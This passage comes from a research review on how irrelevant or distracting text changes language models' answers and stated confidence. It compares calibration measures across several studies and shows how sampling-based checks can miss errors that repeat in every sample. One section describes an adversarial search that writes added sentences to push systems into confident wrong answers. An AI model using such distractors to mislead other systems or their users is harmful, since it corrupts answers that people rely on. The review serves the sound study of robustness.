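The neutral text should closely match the distractor's length. Zhang and colleagues found that even 10 tokens of made-up words changed some answers, and that the damage on GPT-5.4's worst-affected questions kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens. The changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.08$), so a short control cannot show which questions a long one would affect.

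Abstentions can also distort the comparison. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Zhou and colleagues tested refused 2.7% of questions without passages and 36.3% with ten passages that lacked the answer. On a set of Chinese questions, Qwen's Brier score for agreement among samples, excluding refusals, rose only from 0.250 to 0.261, while an overall Brier score that included refusals rose from 0.245 to 0.325. The flip table avoids this problem because it includes every question.

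### What a user who trusts only confident answers would see

Many users and programs act only on answers above some confidence threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows how well this works. Researchers lower the threshold in steps and, at each one, plot the share of questions answered (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (risk). The invented model has only two confidence levels, so its curve has two main points.

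| Answers the user accepts | Coverage | Risk without distractor | Risk with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 90% confidence | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| All answers | 90% | 20% | 30% |

With the distractor, a user who accepts only answers given with 90% confidence receives the same number as before, but two and a half times as many are wrong. An accepted answer is now more likely to be wrong than if the user had accepted every answer without the distractor. A stricter threshold cannot help, because the model never expresses more than 90% confidence.

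The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number. Setiawan computes it by taking the risk $r_k$ among the $k$ most confident answers and averaging over every possible $k$:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

A smaller area under the curve is better. In the example, the area rises from about 0.12 to 0.26, assuming answers with equal confidence are ordered randomly. Two models can have the same area but very different risk among their most confident answers, so a cautious user should look at the left end of the curve.

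The curve shows whether an existing threshold is still safe. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set thresholds on clean text to meet a 95% reliability target. Every system met the target on new clean text and missed it on text with typos and similar noise. For one of the systems, Jev, the noise lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. The curve does not, however, show which errors the distractor caused. Of the 15 wrong answers at 90% confidence in the example, 9 are flips and 6 are for questions the model had not answered correctly before.

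### Whether anyone has reported the rate

A literature search found no study that reports how often irrelevant text turns a correct answer into a confident wrong one. The closest is *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested four systems that choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. The researchers took questions that the systems answered correctly and added short background sentences meant to push each system towards a particular wrong option. They then counted how often the system chose that option with a probability of at least 0.7.

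| System | Initially right answers | Flipped at 0.7 or more | Flipped at 0.7 or more, among answers that began at 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Von | 328 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| Plain Qwen scorer | 285 | 60.4% | 54.5% |

These figures have the right numerator and denominator, and the last column requires high confidence both times. But they come from a deliberate search for damaging text, in which a program tried up to 64 additions per question and used the system's own probabilities to improve them. The added sentences were also on topic. In a sample of 250 successful additions, human judges found that 91.6% were natural and left the correct answer unchanged, so the system may have been right to change its answer in a few cases.

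When the program wrote a single sentence without knowing the target option, 2.2% of Jev's right answers and 8.4% of the plain Qwen scorer's flipped to that option. These rates are closer to those an ordinary distractor might produce, but they count flips at any probability and leave out flips to other wrong options.

Other studies have some of the necessary data. Zhang and colleagues counted flips but did not measure confidence with the added text. Akimitsu had the models rate each problem's difficulty in a separate request, which is not the same as confidence in an answer. Liu and colleagues report average confidence, ECE and AUROC with and without irrelevant passages, but they do not track individual questions in their main results. Setiawan recorded answers, abstentions and confidence for the same questions in every condition, so the rate could be calculated, but only for related and misleading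 passages.

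## What happens to confidence when irrelevant text is added

Experiments seem to disagree about whether irrelevant text makes a model more or less confident. In one, two small models stated higher confidence when given irrelevant passages along with one that contained the answer. In others, added text increased the models' measured uncertainty. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments used different measures of confidence, kinds of text and ways of counting refusals.

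### Irrelevant passages beside a gold one

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues gave a model a question with one gold passage, then the same question with the gold passage and two others. The two extra passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both irrelevant, both related or both misleading. One irrelevant passage explained how to make sourdough bread, when the question was about the party of the president who took the United States into the Paris Agreement. The model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and its confidence in that answer.

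Average confidence rose in both models when the extra passages were irrelevant or related. Ideally, an irrelevant passage, such as one about sourdough, would leave confidence unchanged. The table shows the calibration scores, averaged over four datasets and three positions of the gold passage.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
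|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two related | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two misleading | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

When irrelevant passages were added, Llama's stated confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC of its confidence fell by 11 to 17 points on every dataset, and the position of the passage containing the answer made little difference.

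The evidence for the DeepSeek model is weaker. On Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.576 with the gold passage alone and averaged 0.575 with irrelevant passages. Its AUROC also changed little on HotpotQA and StrategyQA, so the fall in the average comes from Bamboogle. That dataset has only 150 questions, and Liu and colleagues estimate its margin of error at 0.08.

The paper's main text gives AUROC drops of 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for DeepSeek on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. These are evidently percentage points, since the same passage gives the rises in ECE with misleading text as 31.6% and 35.1%, and the ECE scores rose from about 0.11 to above 0.4. But the scores listed by position imply AUROC drops of about 13 points for Llama and 10 for DeepSeek on the same two datasets, so it is unclear which model had the larger drop.

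The rise in ECE could come from higher confidence, lower accuracy or both. Liu and colleagues plot confidence, ECE and AUROC for each kind of passage, but not accuracy. When Mazuryk and colleagues added 14 random passages to a gold one, accuracy fell by less than 3 points. If two irrelevant passages lowered accuracy by no more than that, most of Llama's 7-point rise in ECE came from higher confidence.

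Misleading passages had a different effect, raising ECE about fivefold while average confidence stayed about level. The main change must therefore have been that answers were wrong much more often. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, Llama's AUROC fell as low as 0.290 when the gold passage came first. At that level, a wrong answer usually has higher confidence than a right one, and a user who kept only the most confident answers would do worse than one who picked at random.

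### Irrelevant passages alone

Llama's scores look very different without a gold passage. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.273 and its AUROC 0.738, averaged over the same four datasets. With no passages, they were 0.538 and 0.587. Irrelevant text therefore seems to have greatly improved the model's calibration, although the two results come from separate tests whose prompts may have differed.

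| Dataset | ECE, no passages | ECE, irrelevant passages only | AUROC, no passages | AUROC, irrelevant passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.640 | 0.227 | 0.636 | 0.772 |
| Natural Questions | 0.515 | 0.293 | 0.666 | 0.776 |
| Bamboogle | 0.796 | 0.225 | 0.523 | 0.851 |
| StrategyQA | 0.200 | 0.345 | 0.524 | 0.554 |

One possible reason is that the model lowered its confidence because the passages were useless. Another is that Liu and colleagues count a response as right only if it contains the reference answer, so a refusal counts as wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions at 90% confidence and gets three right. Its ECE is 0.60. If it instead replies "the passages do not contain the answer" to all ten, at 0% confidence, its ECE is 0, the best possible score, even though it has lost its three right answers. Mixing refusals at 0% confidence with ordinary answers would also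 raise AUROC, because every refusal is scored as wrong and has the lowest confidence.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often Llama refused, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, the lower ECE does not show that irrelevant passages made the model more useful.

### Nine measures on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of measure matters, because they applied nine measures to the same questions. They tested a Llama model in English and Qwen-2.5-7B in Chinese. Each model answered with no passages, with ten passages that lacked the answer, and with one gold passage and nine that lacked the answer. They sometimes call the passages that lacked the answer irrelevant, but they chose these passages by searching for text that resembled the question in wording and meaning, so the passages are related to the question.

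In the four verbal measures, the model states its confidence. These measures differ in whether it does so in the same turn as its answer and in how many guesses it gives. Three others use agreement among 16 sampled answers: the entropy of the answers, the share that match the most frequent one, and that answer's lead over the second most frequent. The last two are based on how similar the samples are to one another. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better. In each pair, the first score is for answers given without passages and the second is for answers given with ten related passages.

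| Measure | Llama: none → ten related | Llama: one gold, nine related | Qwen: none → ten related | Qwen: one gold, nine related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, same turn, one guess | 0.445 → 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.477 → 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Verbal, same turn, five guesses | 0.253 → 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.173 → 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Verbal, separate turn, one guess | 0.339 → 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.448 → 0.338 | 0.122 |
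| Verbal, separate turn, five guesses | 0.225 → 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.204 → 0.165 | 0.412 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.126 → 0.305 | 0.030 | 0.253 → 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Share matching the top answer | 0.127 → 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.250 → 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Lead over the runner-up | 0.104 → 0.162 | 0.041 | 0.201 → 0.182 | 0.083 |
| Similarity of samples, eigenvalues | 0.202 → 0.232 | 0.289 | 0.247 → 0.282 | 0.299 |
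| Similarity of samples, degree | 0.200 → 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.236 → 0.277 | 0.297 |

Adding ten related passages improved all eight verbal calibration scores and worsened nine of the ten scores based on samples. Some of the changes are tiny, such as Qwen's rise from 0.253 to 0.256, but the pattern is clear. Whether these passages seem to help or harm calibration therefore usually depends on whether a researcher measures verbal confidence or agreement between samples.

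A better Brier score doesn't mean that the model became less overconfident, though. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of its answers are right, its score is

$$\text{Brier} = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The second term shrinks as accuracy moves away from 50% in either direction. Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 41.1% without passages to 16.8% with ten related ones, which lowered the second term from 0.24 to 0.14. If Qwen had given all its answers the same confidence, the scores in the first row would imply confidence of about 90% without passages and 72% with them. Confidence would then have fallen by 18 points and accuracy by 24, so Qwen would have become more overconfident even though its Brier score improved. Qwen's actual confidence varied between answers, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the score behaves.

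One gold passage largely restored calibration for the agreement-based measures. The calibration score for the share of answers matching the top answer fell to 0.026 for Llama and 0.078 for Qwen (lower is better), much better than with no passages. Using 19 related passages instead of nine changed these two scores by less than 0.01. However, both similarity scores and two of Qwen's verbal scores were worse with the gold passage than with no passages.

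With a gold passage, agreement among samples was also too low for most kinds of question, so the models were underconfident. In the gold-passage test by Liu and colleagues, verbal confidence rose. The two results are compatible because samples can differ in ways that the model's stated percentage doesn't reflect.

### Wrong answers and refusals

The Brier scores above exclude refusals, and Qwen refused 36.3% of questions with related passages, compared with 2.7% without passages. Some of those refusals were sensible because Qwen could not have answered correctly. To identify the unnecessary refusals, Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions by how reliably the model could answer them without passages. The table covers the questions it should have been able to answer. The share of right answers is 100% minus the published rates for wrong answers and refusals.

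| Qwen's response to questions it should know | No passages | Ten related passages | One gold and nine related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.3% | 14.5% | 98.7% |
| Wrong | 21.7% | 50.0% | 1.3% |
| Refused | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |

Qwen gave wrong answers to half of these questions, more than it refused, though Zhou and colleagues emphasise the refusals, which they call over-refusal. The errors are also worse for users, because a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere. The questions were selected based on Qwen's success without passages, which somewhat exaggerates the fall from 78% to 14%, but luck cannot plausibly explain a fall that large.

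On questions that Qwen rarely or never answered correctly from memory, accuracy among the answers it gave went up slightly when the passages were added. A related passage may contain a hint, or the change in wording may lead the model to a different guess.

Larger models seem less likely to abstain. Joren used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the context contained enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. Context was insufficient if it was incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. When the context was insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The smaller models, Mistral 3 and Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even when the context was sufficient.

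Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would also have lost correct answers, because the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in those cases. Some of these answers came from memory, but models given insufficient context also correctly answered many questions they had got wrong with no context.

Joren's comparison is limited as evidence about distractors because the questions with insufficient context are different from those with sufficient context and may be harder. Insufficient context can also include misleading or conflicting passages. In MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context even though each came with 20 passages, but this doesn't mean that all 20 were irrelevant.

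Researchers also score refusals differently. When a model abstains at 0% confidence because its passages do not contain the answer, the scoring method can make its measured calibration better or worse.

| How the study counts the refusal | Effect on ECE or Brier score |
|---|---|
| As a wrong answer, as in Liu and colleagues | Looks better, because confidence was low and the answer was "wrong" |
| Not at all, as in the nine-measure comparison by Zhou and colleagues | Depends only on the questions that the model still answers |
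| As a right answer, as in Setiawan's GRAB-RAG | Looks worse, because confidence was low and the answer was "right" |

All three choices are defensible, but they answer different questions.

### When a benchmark reports lower certainty

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, found that irrelevant documents reduced both accuracy and certainty. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions with ten retrieved documents, then added ten documents drawn at random from the same database. They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of options meant to contain the right one a fixed share of the time, in this case 90%. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

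1. The model assigns a probability $p_c$ to each option $c$.
2. On a set of practice questions, the researchers calculate 1 minus the probability of the right option. They find the threshold $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of these values do not exceed.
3. For a new question, they keep every option for which $1 - p_c \le \hat{q}$.

The set size is the number of options kept, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The second version adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most likely, and the benchmark averages the set sizes from the two versions. The table shows results for the simplest retrieval method. In ODEX, the model has to supply missing code. In LCA, it has to supply the message that describes a code change, and in DialFact, it has to judge whether evidence supports a claim made in conversation.

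| Dataset | No documents | Ten retrieved | Ten retrieved and ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODEX: accuracy | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| ODEX: set size | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| LCA: accuracy | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| LCA: set size | 4.64 | 2.46 | 4.47 |
| DialFact: accuracy | 47% | 72% | 47% |
| DialFact: set size | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.36 |

The set can grow without the model becoming less confident in its answers. Suppose a model always assigns 90% probability to one of three options and 5% to each of the others. If its top option is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 0.10 and the set contains only that option. If accuracy falls to 70% while the probabilities stay the same, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the set contains all three.

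Something similar may have happened on LCA and DialFact. The sets still contained the right answer about 90% of the time after accuracy collapsed, which suggests that Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the threshold with the random documents present. If they did, set size reflects the fall in accuracy as well as any change in the model's probabilities, so the sets can grow even if the model is more confident than before.

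Distraction may not fully explain the collapse in accuracy. On LCA and DialFact, adding ten random documents lowered accuracy almost to its level without documents. With Fusion, another retrieval method tested, the software cut the combined documents to 4,000 tokens before the model saw them. If the random documents pushed useful ones past that limit, the drop came from missing evidence rather than distraction. LCA has only 82 test questions, though a fall of 54 points is too large to be chance.

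*Lost in the Noise* measured uncertainty from token probabilities. The researchers gave models between zero and ten related distractors per question and calculated the entropy at each token from its ten most likely options:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is near zero when one of the ten candidate tokens has almost all the probability, and highest when all ten are equally likely. A response's final score uses its ten highest-entropy tokens. This score rose steadily with the number of distractors, and the researchers concluded that distractors lower the model's confidence.

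The score measures the most uncertain parts of a response, which may not be in the final answer. Longer responses have more chances to include such parts, and the same study found that models reason for longer when a distractor resembles the question. The score could therefore rise even if a typical token were no less certain. A model can also show uncertainty in its reasoning and then give a firm answer, as DeepSeek R1 did with 175 in the CatAttack experiment.

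Both results are compatible with the rise in verbal confidence when irrelevant passages are added. A user might see a higher confidence percentage beside an answer even though the model was less certain of the answer's tokens and, with the irrelevant text added, gets that type of question wrong more often.

### Instructions to answer only from the context

*URAG* prompts the model to answer "using only the provided context". If the documents are off-topic, a model that follows this instruction should decline to answer, even if it could answer correctly without them.

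Nguyen and colleagues created a variant of DialFact by replacing the evidence with documents about health care while keeping the questions and expected answers. The model must choose whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not provide enough information. If a claim is about pasta and every document is about medicine, "not enough information" is the sensible choice, but the benchmark marks it wrong whenever the original evidence supported or refuted the claim. High confidence in that choice would then look like overconfidence, even though the model had followed its instructions.

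Llama-3.2-3B scored 27% on this variant with no documents and 24% with simple retrieval, or about six fewer correct answers out of 200. Its average set size fell slightly, from 2.73 to 2.62, so off-topic documents alone did not make this model less certain by the benchmark's measure. Both scores are below the 33% expected from blind guessing, which suggests that the model favoured an option that is seldom scored as correct, as it would if it often chose "not enough information".

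Whether a model fails by refusing a question it can otherwise answer therefore depends on the prompt. A study of irrelevant text should report its prompt along with its calibration scores. Otherwise, readers may be unable to tell whether the model refused because it followed the prompt or because the added text made it worse at recognizing which questions it can answer.

### How far the results can be reconciled

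The table puts the main results together.

| Study | Starting point | Added text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One gold passage | Two irrelevant passages | Verbal confidence | Confidence rose; AUROC fell clearly in one of two models |
| Liu and colleagues | No passages | Irrelevant passages | Verbal confidence | ECE improved on three of four datasets |
| Zhou and colleagues | No passages | Ten related passages | Verbal confidence | All eight Brier scores improved |
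| Zhou and colleagues | No passages | Ten related passages | Sampled answers | Nine of ten Brier scores worsened |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Ten retrieved documents | Ten random documents | Prediction-set size | Uncertainty rose on two of three datasets |
| *Lost in the Noise* | No distractors | Up to ten related distractors | Token entropy | Uncertainty rose |

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is the difference in how confidence was measured, since the nine-measure comparison varied the measure while keeping the questions and passages the same. Measures based on samples or probabilities mostly got worse or showed more uncertainty. Verbal confidence mostly became better calibrated when the model started with no passages, but became worse calibrated when it started with a gold passage.

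That contrast suggests a second explanation, the model's starting point. With only a gold passage, Llama's ECE was 0.093, which left little room for improvement. Without passages it was 0.538, because the model was badly overconfident in answers from memory, and almost anything that lowered its confidence would have helped. Ordinary search results also lowered average ECE for all four models that Liu and colleagues compared with and without retrieval. They contrast this with an axiomatic study by Soudani and colleagues, in which most other uncertainty measures became worse calibrated when retrieval was added. Adding passages can therefore improve or damage calibration, depending on what the model had before.

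At least for Llama and the artificial passages tested, ECE was much higher with text that offered a wrong answer than with text that offered none. When a gold passage was also present, irrelevant and related passages had similar effects on ECE, and misleading ones were several times worse. Without a gold passage, Llama's ECE was 0.273 with irrelevant text, 0.258 with related text and 0.777 with misleading text.

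The role of model size is still unclear. Liu, Zhou, Nguyen and their colleagues tested models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Joren's results suggest that larger models answer more readily when the context is insufficient, which could produce more confident errors and fewer refusals. However, those models are from 2024, and the comparison did not hold the questions fixed. These results therefore don't establish whether the newest commercial models become more confident when they read irrelevant text.

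The evidence suggests that when a small model has a gold passage, adding irrelevant passages can raise its stated confidence without improving its answers. It also suggests that the added passages can make that confidence less useful for spotting errors.

### The gap for math problems

These results come mainly from questions about facts, documents and code. GSM-IC, GSM-NoOp and the other math benchmarks described earlier did not measure confidence, and *Lost in the Noise* used its arithmetic problems with irrelevant details to study attention. This work therefore doesn't show whether a model that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis is as confident in its answer of 185 as it would have been in the correct answer, 190.

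The results for passages may not apply to math problems. A math problem contains everything needed to solve it, so it resembles a question with a gold passage, and verbal confidence might rise as it did there. But an irrelevant number can also lead to a specific wrong answer, as a misleading passage can. Abstaining is rarely appropriate on these problems, so refusals would complicate the scores much less than they do in retrieval. Researchers could test the effect on confidence by asking a model for an answer and a confidence on each GSM-IC problem, with and without the inserted sentence, and counting how often a correct answer changes to a confident wrong one.

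## Why agreement among sampled answers can miss distractor errors

A user who suspects that an irrelevant clause has misled a model could ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. Self-consistency and semantic entropy automate this check. The check works when the distractor misleads the model only some of the time. If it misleads the model every time, the wrong answers all agree and the model looks certain.

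### How the two measures work

Self-consistency draws $n$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to the same prompt and returns the most frequent answer $\hat{a}$. Its confidence is the share of samples that match:

$$\text{conf} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when a sample matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. This works for numbers and multiple-choice options. Sentences are harder to compare, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

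Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning first. In the form that Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, give, it has four steps:

1. Sample $n$ answers and compute the probability of each from its tokens.
2. Divide each of these probabilities by their sum, so that the $n$ values add up to 1.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group $C_k$, and add up the values in each group to get $p(C_k)$. A second model usually decides whether two answers imply each other.
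4. Compute the entropy over the $K$ groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(C_k)\,\log p(C_k)$$

Entropy is 0 when every answer falls into one group, and it grows as probability spreads over more groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace $p(C_k)$.

### Ten samples of the bakery problem

In the opening bakery problem, the right answer is 19, and a model that wrongly subtracts the neighbouring shop's 3 loaves answers 16. The table shows what happens if someone samples ten answers. Entropy is calculated from the share of samples giving each answer, using natural logarithms.

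| | No distractor | Distractor misleads three samples | Distractor misleads six samples | Distractor misleads all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Ten 19s | Seven 19s, three 16s | Four 19s, six 16s | Ten 16s |
| Most frequent answer | 19 | 19 | 16 | 16 |
| Agreement | 100% | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0 |

If the distractor changes three of the ten sampled answers from 19 to 16, the majority vote is still right. If it changes six, the vote is wrong, but the user can see that the answers disagree. If it changes all ten, both measures have the same values as without the distractor, so no threshold can separate the wrong 16 from the right 19.

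All ten samples come from the same prompt, which contains the sentence about the loaves, so they measure how much the answers vary given that prompt, not whether the prompt misled the model. Drawing more samples only measures the same spread more precisely. If the distracted model answers 16 with 98% probability, all ten samples will be 16 about 82% of the time, and about 98% of a thousand samples will give that same wrong answer.

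A similar effect occurs within long answers, where each claim builds on the text before it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. The earlier text was the model's own mistake, not a distractor, but the result fits the idea that an error in shared text can make later errors look more certain.

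### Majority votes on GSM-IC

GSM-IC, which adds one irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems, gives the best evidence that voting can help. Shi and colleagues compared code-davinci-002's most likely answer with a majority vote over 20 sampled answers.

| Prompting method | Original problems: one answer → vote | With an irrelevant sentence: one answer → vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% → 96.0% | 72.4% → 88.1% |
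| Least-to-most | 94.0% → 99.0% | 77.5% → 93.4% |
| Writing a program | 83.0% → 91.0% | 54.4% → 74.6% |
| Chain of thought, no worked example | 44.0% → 76.0% | 29.0% → 64.3% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the irrelevant sentence lowered the score by 22.6 points when the model answered once but by only 7.9 points with voting. With least-to-most prompting, voting also removed about two thirds of the loss. The gain in the last row is the largest, but it is weak evidence about distraction because voting helped almost as much on the original problems.

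With either of the first two methods, the right answer appeared in at least one of the 20 samples for 99.7% of the problems. So at most 0.3% of the problems, or about 12 of the 4,000 tested, could have produced 20 identical wrong answers. Across the 4,000 problems, the distractor almost always misled some samples and not others.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the vote was still wrong on about 12% of the problems, and in nearly all of these at least one sample had the right answer. Some of those votes may have had a large majority for the wrong answer. If 19 of 20 samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 95% even though the remaining sample is right. Even the best combination, least-to-most prompting with voting, got every tested version right for only 45 of the 100 original problems.

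Shi and colleagues tested voting only on code-davinci-002, not on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Nearly all chatbots now have similar training, which may make their samples more alike.

### When a random document makes samples agree

In GSM-IC, sampled answers still disagreed enough for a vote to be useful despite the distractor. Retrieved documents can reduce disagreement even when they are irrelevant to the question. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without a document and proposes five axioms for how uncertainty should change between the two.

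| Axiom | Answer after adding the document | Relation of the document to the answers | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | Same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Negatively consistent | Same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Positively changed | Different | Contradicts the old answer and supports the new one | Fall |
| Negatively changed | Different | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
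| Neutrally consistent | Same | No bearing on the answer | Stay about the same |

The five axioms assume that the document is true and does not contradict itself. The last axiom resembles the Noise Invariance rule of Liu and colleagues. None of the axioms covers an irrelevant document that changes the answer, which is what happens when a distractor turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, with ten samples per question. Adding a document usually lowered uncertainty whether or not the answer was right, so the measures mostly satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to fall and violated the two that require it to rise.

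One of the seven, the degree measure, is easy to compare with the bakery example. It is 1 minus the average similarity $w_{ij}$ between pairs of samples:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}$$

If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others, ten matching answers score 0, a split of six to four scores 0.48, and ten different answers score 0.90.

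On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, Mistral's uncertainty score averaged 0.48 with no document, 0.05 with one document drawn at random from the collection, 0.03 with a gold document, and 0.07 with search results from BM25. By this measure, Mistral looked nearly as certain after reading a random document as after reading the right one.

Questions whose answer stayed the same show the opposite pattern. The table gives the average degree score before and after adding a random document.

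| Model and dataset | All questions | Questions with an unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Natural Questions | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.27 → 0.33 |
| Llama-2, TriviaQA | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| Llama-2, PopQA | 0.52 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.31 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.21 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.06 → 0.13 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.14 |

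Uncertainty rose slightly on unchanged answers in both models, though the rises on PopQA were not statistically significant. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the answer changed. For Mistral on PopQA, uncertainty with the random document averaged 0.14 on unchanged answers, so it must have averaged less than 0.05 on changed ones to bring the overall figure down that far. The changed answers must also have made up roughly two thirds of the questions or more. Uncertainty on those questions had averaged at least 0.48 before the document was added, so Mistral's samples went from widely scattered to almost unanimous.

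Llama-2's results are less extreme. Its changed answers on PopQA must have averaged about 0.32 with the random document, close to the average for its unchanged answers, so its samples still disagreed considerably.

Near-unanimity could mean that Mistral gave the same wrong answer in every sample or that it refused every time. Ten refusals have the same meaning, so the degree measure treats them as perfect agreement. If Mistral had refused 64% of the PopQA questions in all ten samples and kept its old answer on the rest, the average would be the reported 0.05, so uniform refusals could explain the whole fall. The prompt makes refusals on that scale less likely because it required an answer ("MUST respond with an answer") and allowed the model to use memory, but small models do not always follow such instructions.

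The prompts also differed in answer length, which could affect agreement because shorter answers can differ in fewer ways. The prompt with a document asked for at most ten tokens, while the one without a document set no limit. Soudani and colleagues also counted an answer as unchanged only if it matched the old one token for token, so a shorter answer with the same meaning would count as changed.

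Their results for ordinary search come closer to right-to-wrong flips. When BM25 passages turned a right answer wrong, Llama-2's degree score fell from 0.32 to 0.13 on PopQA and from 0.30 to 0.16 on Natural Questions. Mistral's fell from 0.26 to 0.09 and from 0.24 to 0.14 on the same datasets. On TriviaQA, neither model's score changed much. A lower score means more agreement, so in four of the six model-dataset pairs, the samples agreed more on the new wrong answer than they had on the old right one. Some of the answers counted as wrong may again be refusals or rewordings, and some of the search results may have been misleading.

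Measures based on token probabilities did not always fall. Predictive entropy, the average negative log probability of the sampled answers, rose on TriviaQA for both models with a random document (from 1.14 to 1.42 for Llama-2). The degree measure fell slightly on the same questions.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Three studies measured how often samples agree on a wrong answer when no distractor has been added. They show that such agreement is a common way for sampling to miss errors, but they did not measure how often a distractor causes it.

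In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and inconsistent if even one differs. They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but comparing its samples misses a greater share of its remaining errors.

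They then tested how well several methods separated right answers from each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
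| Probe with a second model added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly partly because of how Tan and colleagues defined these errors. They selected errors on which the samples agreed, so a right answer can at best tie with them on entropy. The drops in performance for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't force them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from the numbers inside a model. To improve its predictions, Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal numbers, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Even a 3-billion-parameter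 model was useful as the second model, though larger ones worked better.

A second model may help less when a distractor causes the error. Amiraz and colleagues found that different models largely agreed on which passages were distracting, so a second model that reads the same passage could make the same mistake. Giving the second model only the question might avoid this. Tan and colleagues tested neither setup, because their questions had no passages.

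Ma and colleagues studied questions on which every sampled answer had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is always 0 in such cases, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. They proposed using the model's raw token scores instead, because converting them into probabilities discards how large they were. This raised AUROC on the unanimous answers to between 0.59 and 0.67, but the raw scores still come from one prompt, so a distractor could distort them too.

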